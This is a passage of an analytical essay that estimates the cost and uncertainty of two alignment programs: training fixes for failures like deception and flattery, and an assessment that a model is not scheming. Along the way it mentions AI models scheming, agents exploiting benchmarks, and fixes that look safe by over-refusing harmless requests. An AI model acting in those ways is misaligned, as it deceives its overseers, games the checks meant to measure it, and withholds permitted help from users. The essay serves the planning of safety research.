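| Capabilities research | 10 | 0.55 | 3.5 times |
| Alignment experiments on small models | 5 | 0.8 | 3.6 times |
| Conceptual alignment research | 1.24 | 1 | 1.2 times |

Checking has halved the gain in labour, but the alignment experiments still keep pace with capabilities research because they depend less on chips. This advantage would shrink when the researchers moved to production models, whose experiments need far more compute.

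Another objection is that companies could give safety teams the newest models first, or more of the compute. But a company under commercial pressure has reasons to do the opposite, and extra agents would do little for the conceptual work listed in the table, where people are the bottleneck.

The important quantity is how much safety work gets done before AI reaches a given level. Suppose that, at the old pace of research, a dangerous capability was four years away and preparing for it would have taken three years. If capabilities research doubles its overall pace, the capability arrives in two years, so safety research has to go at least 1.5 times as fast to finish in time. At the speeds in the table, with the work done in sequence, two years of experiments and one of conceptual work would take about 1.4 years, which leaves some room. One year of experiments and two of conceptual work would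 take 1.9 years. Three years of conceptual work would take 2.4 years and finish too late.

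## Two alignment programs estimated with all three methods

Suppose an AI company plans two alignment programs for a model it is about to train. Program A will develop and check training fixes for ten measurable failures, such as deception and flattery. Program B will produce a trustworthy assessment that the model is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing its own goals. Some inputs to their forecasts come from real projects, and the rest are assumptions chosen for illustration.

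### Program A: three estimates

The company needs to define what counts as finished before it estimates anything. We assume that the model has about 70 billion parameters, and that a failure counts as fixed when a training method closes at least a quarter of the headroom on an automated audit, doesn't make the model refuse more harmless requests, and passes a human check.

The condition about refusals is needed because a model can easily look safer by refusing more requests. In Anthropic's week-long search on a 32-billion-parameter model, the highest-scoring method reached 48 but made the model refuse too many harmless requests. The best method that passed every check scored 22.

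The threshold also greatly affects cost. In *Athanor*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four agents train a raw 4-billion-parameter model into a general assistant. The model's score reached about 60 after $2,400, and the last six points cost about $8,000 more.

All three estimates use these inputs:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher's time | $150 an hour | Measured (Anthropic) |
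| Model calls | $4 per agent-hour | Measured on small models (Anthropic) |
| Chips | $3.49 an hour | Measured, median rental price in October 2026 (Zhou and colleagues) |
| Week-long search for all ten failures | 2,016 agent-hours and 16,128 chip-hours | Measured, if everything ran throughout (Anthropic) |
| Methods scored in that search | 227 | Measured on a 72-billion-parameter model (Anthropic) |

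At these prices, the week-long search cost about $64,000.

**Analogy.** That search and the matching one on the 32-billion-parameter model are the closest precedents, because each dealt with ten failures on a large model. Two less similar projects trained much smaller models. Wen and colleagues spent $18,000 on one problem, which would be $180,000 for ten. Zhou and colleagues spent $11,800 to improve six abilities, using 416 agent-hours and 3,086 chip-hours, which would be about $20,000 for ten. The median of $20,000, $64,000 and $180,000 is $64,000.

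None of these projects recorded its total human labour. The closest figure comes from *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent*, in which a person watched the agent for one to two hours a day. At 1.5 hours a day, a week of watching adds about 10 researcher-hours and brings the estimate to $66,000.

**Formula.** A simple parametric model for this work is

cost = failures × methods tried × cost per method + checking

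In the week-long search, each scored method took 8.9 agent-hours and 71 chip-hours, which cost $283. The searches on small models scored about 150 methods per failure, but they reached about 80% of their final score in the first quarter of the run. The forecast therefore assumes 40 methods per failure. It also assumes that a person spends four hours checking each of the best three. The result is

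10 × 40 × $283 + 30 × 4 × $150 = $131,000

Some of those methods will be unusable. Only 137 of the 227 in the week-long search passed all the checks for side effects. At that rate, 40 attempts would leave about 24 candidates.

**Task list.** The third estimate adds up the tasks that the company can name.

| Task | Researcher-hours | Agent-hours | Chip-hours | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set up training and scoring | 160 | | | Assumed |
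| Inspect 100 candidate benchmarks | 167 | | | 50 items per benchmark measured (Anthropic); two minutes per item and number of candidates assumed |
| Repair benchmarks that agents exploit | 80 | | | Assumed |
| Search for fixes | | 3,600 | 28,800 | Eight chips per agent measured (Anthropic); five agents for three days per failure assumed |
| Combine ten fixes in one model | 40 | 1,008 | 8,064 | Assumed to take half a week-long search |
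| Check the best three methods per failure | 120 | | | Assumed |
| Administration | 113 | | | Assumed, 20% of other human work |
| Total | 680 | 4,608 | 36,864 | |

The total cost is $249,000, of which $102,000 is human labour.

### Combining the three answers

The largest estimate is almost four times the smallest, mainly because the methods include different amounts of researcher time. The analogy includes 10 researcher-hours, the formula 120 and the task list 680. It is better to fill the known gaps before averaging, because otherwise the missing hours are treated as zero. With 680 researcher-hours in each, the estimates are $166,000, $215,000 and $249,000.

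The remaining differences come from assumptions about the search. The analogy assumes that one search can fix all ten failures, while the formula counts ten searches and the task list adds the work of combining their results. In the week-long search, 141 of the 227 methods improved all ten failures at once, which supports the single-search assumption. But such improvements may be too small to count as fixes. The winning method on the 32-billion-parameter model closed a quarter of the headroom on only four of the ten failures.

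The three estimates have an average of $210,000 and a median of $215,000, so it hardly matters which is used. The averaged forecast is 680 researcher-hours, 3,400 agent-hours and 27,000 chip-hours. Averaging can't correct errors in the chip-hours or researcher-hours, because all three estimates took their chip use from the same week-long searches and now share the same guess for researcher-hours.

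### A range from past errors

The range of $166,000 to $249,000 shows only how closely the three calculations agree, so it is not a range for the actual cost. In *An Effort Prediction Interval Approach Based on the Empirical Distribution*, Jørgensen and Sjøberg base that range on the accuracy of earlier estimates, and demonstrate the method on 145 software projects.

The company has no earlier forecasts of this kind, so it has to estimate its likely error from other people's forecasts. *over under estimation factor for most estimates* (2022) analyses 8,252 small software tasks. People underestimated 30% of them, overestimated 33% and got the rest exactly right. Its author uses a factor of two in either direction as a rule of thumb. Those tasks took a few hours at most, so the rule might suit the four-hour checks in the task list but is probably too narrow for a whole research program.

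The chemical laboratory that Meadows and Marquis studied is a better match, because its projects were research. There, 38% of projects stayed within their cost estimates and 25% cost more than 2.4 times the estimate. If the ratio of actual to estimated cost is log-normal (an assumption), those two points lie 0.305 standard deviations below the middle of the bell curve and 0.675 above it. The standard deviation is then

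σ = ln(2.4) / (0.305 + 0.675) = 0.89

and the median ratio is e^(0.305 × 0.89), or 1.31. Program A therefore has an even chance of costing more than $275,000. The 80% prediction interval runs from 0.42 to 4.1 times the estimate, or from about $90,000 to $870,000.

This range is uncomfortably wide, and a 1960s chemical laboratory may be a poor guide to AI agents. The company could limit its spending by stopping every search after three days, but then it would be uncertain how many failures it would fix.

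### Revising Program A after two failures

Once the company has finished work on two of the ten failures, it has its own evidence. The table compares the plan for those two with invented results. It excludes the set-up, which cost $29,000 as planned, including its share of administration.

| Resource | Planned | Actual (invented) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher-hours | 98 | 230 | 2.3 |
| Agent-hours | 680 | 800 | 1.2 |
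| Chip-hours | 5,400 | 6,800 | 1.3 |
| Cost | $36,000 | $61,000 | 1.69 |

The planner could multiply the rest of the budget by 1.69, but two failures might happen to be unusually hard. A weighted average of the pilot and the past errors allows for this. The weight on the pilot is

σ₀² / (σ₀² + σₚ²)

where σ₀ is the spread of past errors, 0.89, and σₚ is how far the ratio for two failures typically strays from the ratio for the whole program. If σₚ is 0.45 (an assumption), the pilot gets about 80% of the weight. The averaging is done on logarithms, so the revised ratio is 1.31^0.2 × 1.69^0.8 = 1.61.

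The revised ratio raises the budget for the other eight failures from $145,000 to $233,000. Adding the $90,000 already spent brings the forecast for the whole program to $323,000. The spread of the revised ratio is 1/√(1/0.89² + 1/0.45²), or 0.40. Chance differences among the eight remaining failures raise this to 0.46, so the 80% interval for the program runs from about $220,000 to $510,000. The pilot raised the forecast by less than a fifth and narrowed the range, so the top is now 2.3 times the bottom instead of almost ten times.

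The separate lines also show that human labour caused most of the overrun, so the company needs more reviewers rather than more chips. At the pilot's rate, the last eight failures would take 920 researcher-hours instead of 392.

All of this assumes that the company picked the two failures at random. If it started with the easiest, the revised forecast is still too low.

### Program B: where each method stops

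Program B is finished when outside reviewers accept a calibrated assessment that shows a low risk of scheming. Bowkis and colleagues worry mainly about undetected errors in the assessment, but the program can also fail visibly if the researchers find no way to align the model.

An estimate by analogy would need a finished assessment with recorded hours and a verdict that later proved right, and no such precedent exists. The closest experiment with agents, the 60-hour search on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, covered only ten measurable failures. METR's review of Anthropic's research speed is closer in form because outsiders examined a company's internal evidence and reached a judgment. But it addressed a different question, and the 11 weeks it took are elapsed time, not labour.

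A formula needs something to count, and the obvious choice is tests. If the company assumes 200 tests at 20 researcher-hours each, the formula gives 4,000 hours, or two researcher-years. The trouble is that tests for scheming share assumptions and may all be wrong together. If the errors of any two tests have correlation *ρ*, then *n* tests are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With *ρ* at 0.2 (an assumption), 200 tests are worth 4.9 independent tests and 400 are worth 4.95. Doubling the work adds about 1% to the evidence, so the number of tests measures spending rather than progress.

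A task list is slightly more informative. The company might assume three researcher-years to build tests, three to train weaker models to scheme and see whether the tests catch them, three to study the new model's internal workings, one to combine the evidence and two for outside review, for a total of 12. This is a minimum, because someone also has to establish how well the results on weaker models apply to the new one, and nobody knows what work that would require.

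### A spread over orders of magnitude

For the part that nobody can list, the company can use the log-uniform distribution that Cotton-Barratt recommends for problems of unknown difficulty. If the company assumes that this part would take people between 10 and 100,000 researcher-years without AI, each of the four tenfold ranges has a 25% chance of containing the true figure.

| Effort on the unknown part (researcher-years) | Chance of success |
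|---|---|
| 30 | 12% |
| 100 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 50% |
| 10,000 | 75% |

A team of 50 researchers working for two years would put in 100 researcher-years and have a 25% chance of success. At 2,000 hours a year and $150 an hour, that would cost $30 million, and the 12 researcher-years of predictable work would cost another $3.6 million. If agents tripled the team's output, the chance of success would rise to 37%.

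These are chances of producing a sound assessment, and reviewers might accept an unsound one. The chance of a sound assessment within the first 50 researcher-years is 17.5%. Suppose that reviewers would accept a sound assessment 90% of the time, and that if the team has no sound one, there is a 10% chance that it submits a flawed one and they accept it. The probability that an accepted assessment is sound is then

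(0.175 × 0.9) / (0.175 × 0.9 + 0.825 × 0.1) = 66%

So about a third of acceptances at that stage would be mistakes, even with reviewers who are usually right. The share is higher for harder problems, because fewer of the assessments are sound.

### Revising Program B after a year without success

If the team works for a year without success, it has spent 50 researcher-years and can rule out any difficulty below that. Its chance of succeeding in the second year is

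ln(100/50) / ln(100,000/50) = 9%

Before the program started, the company had a 25% chance of success within two years. The median total effort has risen from 1,000 researcher-years to about 2,200. The pilot for Program A narrowed the forecast to a useful range, but a failed year on Program B rules out only the low end of a very wide range.

The calculation also ignores how the team spent the year. *Solving Problems of Unknown Difficulty* (Wu, 2026) models someone who divides effort among approaches of unknown quality, so failure could mean either that an approach is bad or that the problem is hard. For example, suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy or hard, and each approach has a 50% chance of being good. In a year, a good approach has a 60% chance of solving an easy problem and a 5% chance of solving a hard one.

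If the whole team tries one approach and fails, the probability that the problem is easy falls only from 50% to 42%, so the company has reason to try another approach. If five teams each give a different approach a full year and all fail, the probability falls to 16%, and the company has much more reason to expect a long program and perhaps to delay the model.

Progress on parts of the problem is also weak evidence. The team may have built excellent tests in its first year, but nearly all of the difficulty could be in working out what the results imply about the real model.

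### Records to keep

Both forecasts rely on assumptions that a few years of records could replace. Programs run by agents can collect much of this data automatically. Zhou and colleagues recorded every request, the ancestry of every trained model, the full text of every agent session and every version of the agents' files, so they could trace each score back to the work that produced it. In contrast, the architecture project didn't systematically log how many tokens it used and could only estimate the total as tens of millions.

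An alignment program should record:

- **The forecast, frozen before work starts.** It should state the finish line, the amount of each resource, a probability or range, and the source of every input. Anthropic's agents had to submit a description of each method before seeing its results, so that they couldn't rewrite their reasoning afterwards. Planners need the same rule.
- **Researcher-hours by task.** Building evaluations, repairing them and checking results should each have their own line, because these are the largest guesses in the forecast for Program A.
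- **Agent-hours, with the name of the model.** The record should separate working time from waiting time. In the project by Zhou and colleagues, the agents worked for only about 9% of their 416 hours.
- **Chip-hours by use.** In the same project, 54% of the available chip-hours went to training and 22% to evaluation, so a budget for training alone would have been far too small.
- **Every attempt, including the failures.** Each entry should name the approach, so that a planner can tell five failed approaches from one approach that failed five times. Wen and colleagues point out that researchers usually publish only what worked, whereas agents log their dead ends by default.
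- **Tasks that nobody planned.** The date and the reason for each one show how fast the work is growing.
- **Repeated measurements of the winning result.** Zhou and colleagues measured 23 of their best models again, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones. A failure shouldn't count as fixed because of one lucky score.
- **Errors found after acceptance, and the hours spent repairing them.** The record has to stay open for these after the program ends.

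Anyone with these records could calculate Program A's overrun and check whether the actual total fell within the forecast range. Program B is harder to score because a 25% chance is consistent with either outcome. The company could add smaller forecasts that resolve within months, such as the probability that an outside team can train a scheming model that the tests miss. If it made twenty independent forecasts of 25% and fifteen of the events happened, it would have good reason to also distrust its larger forecast.
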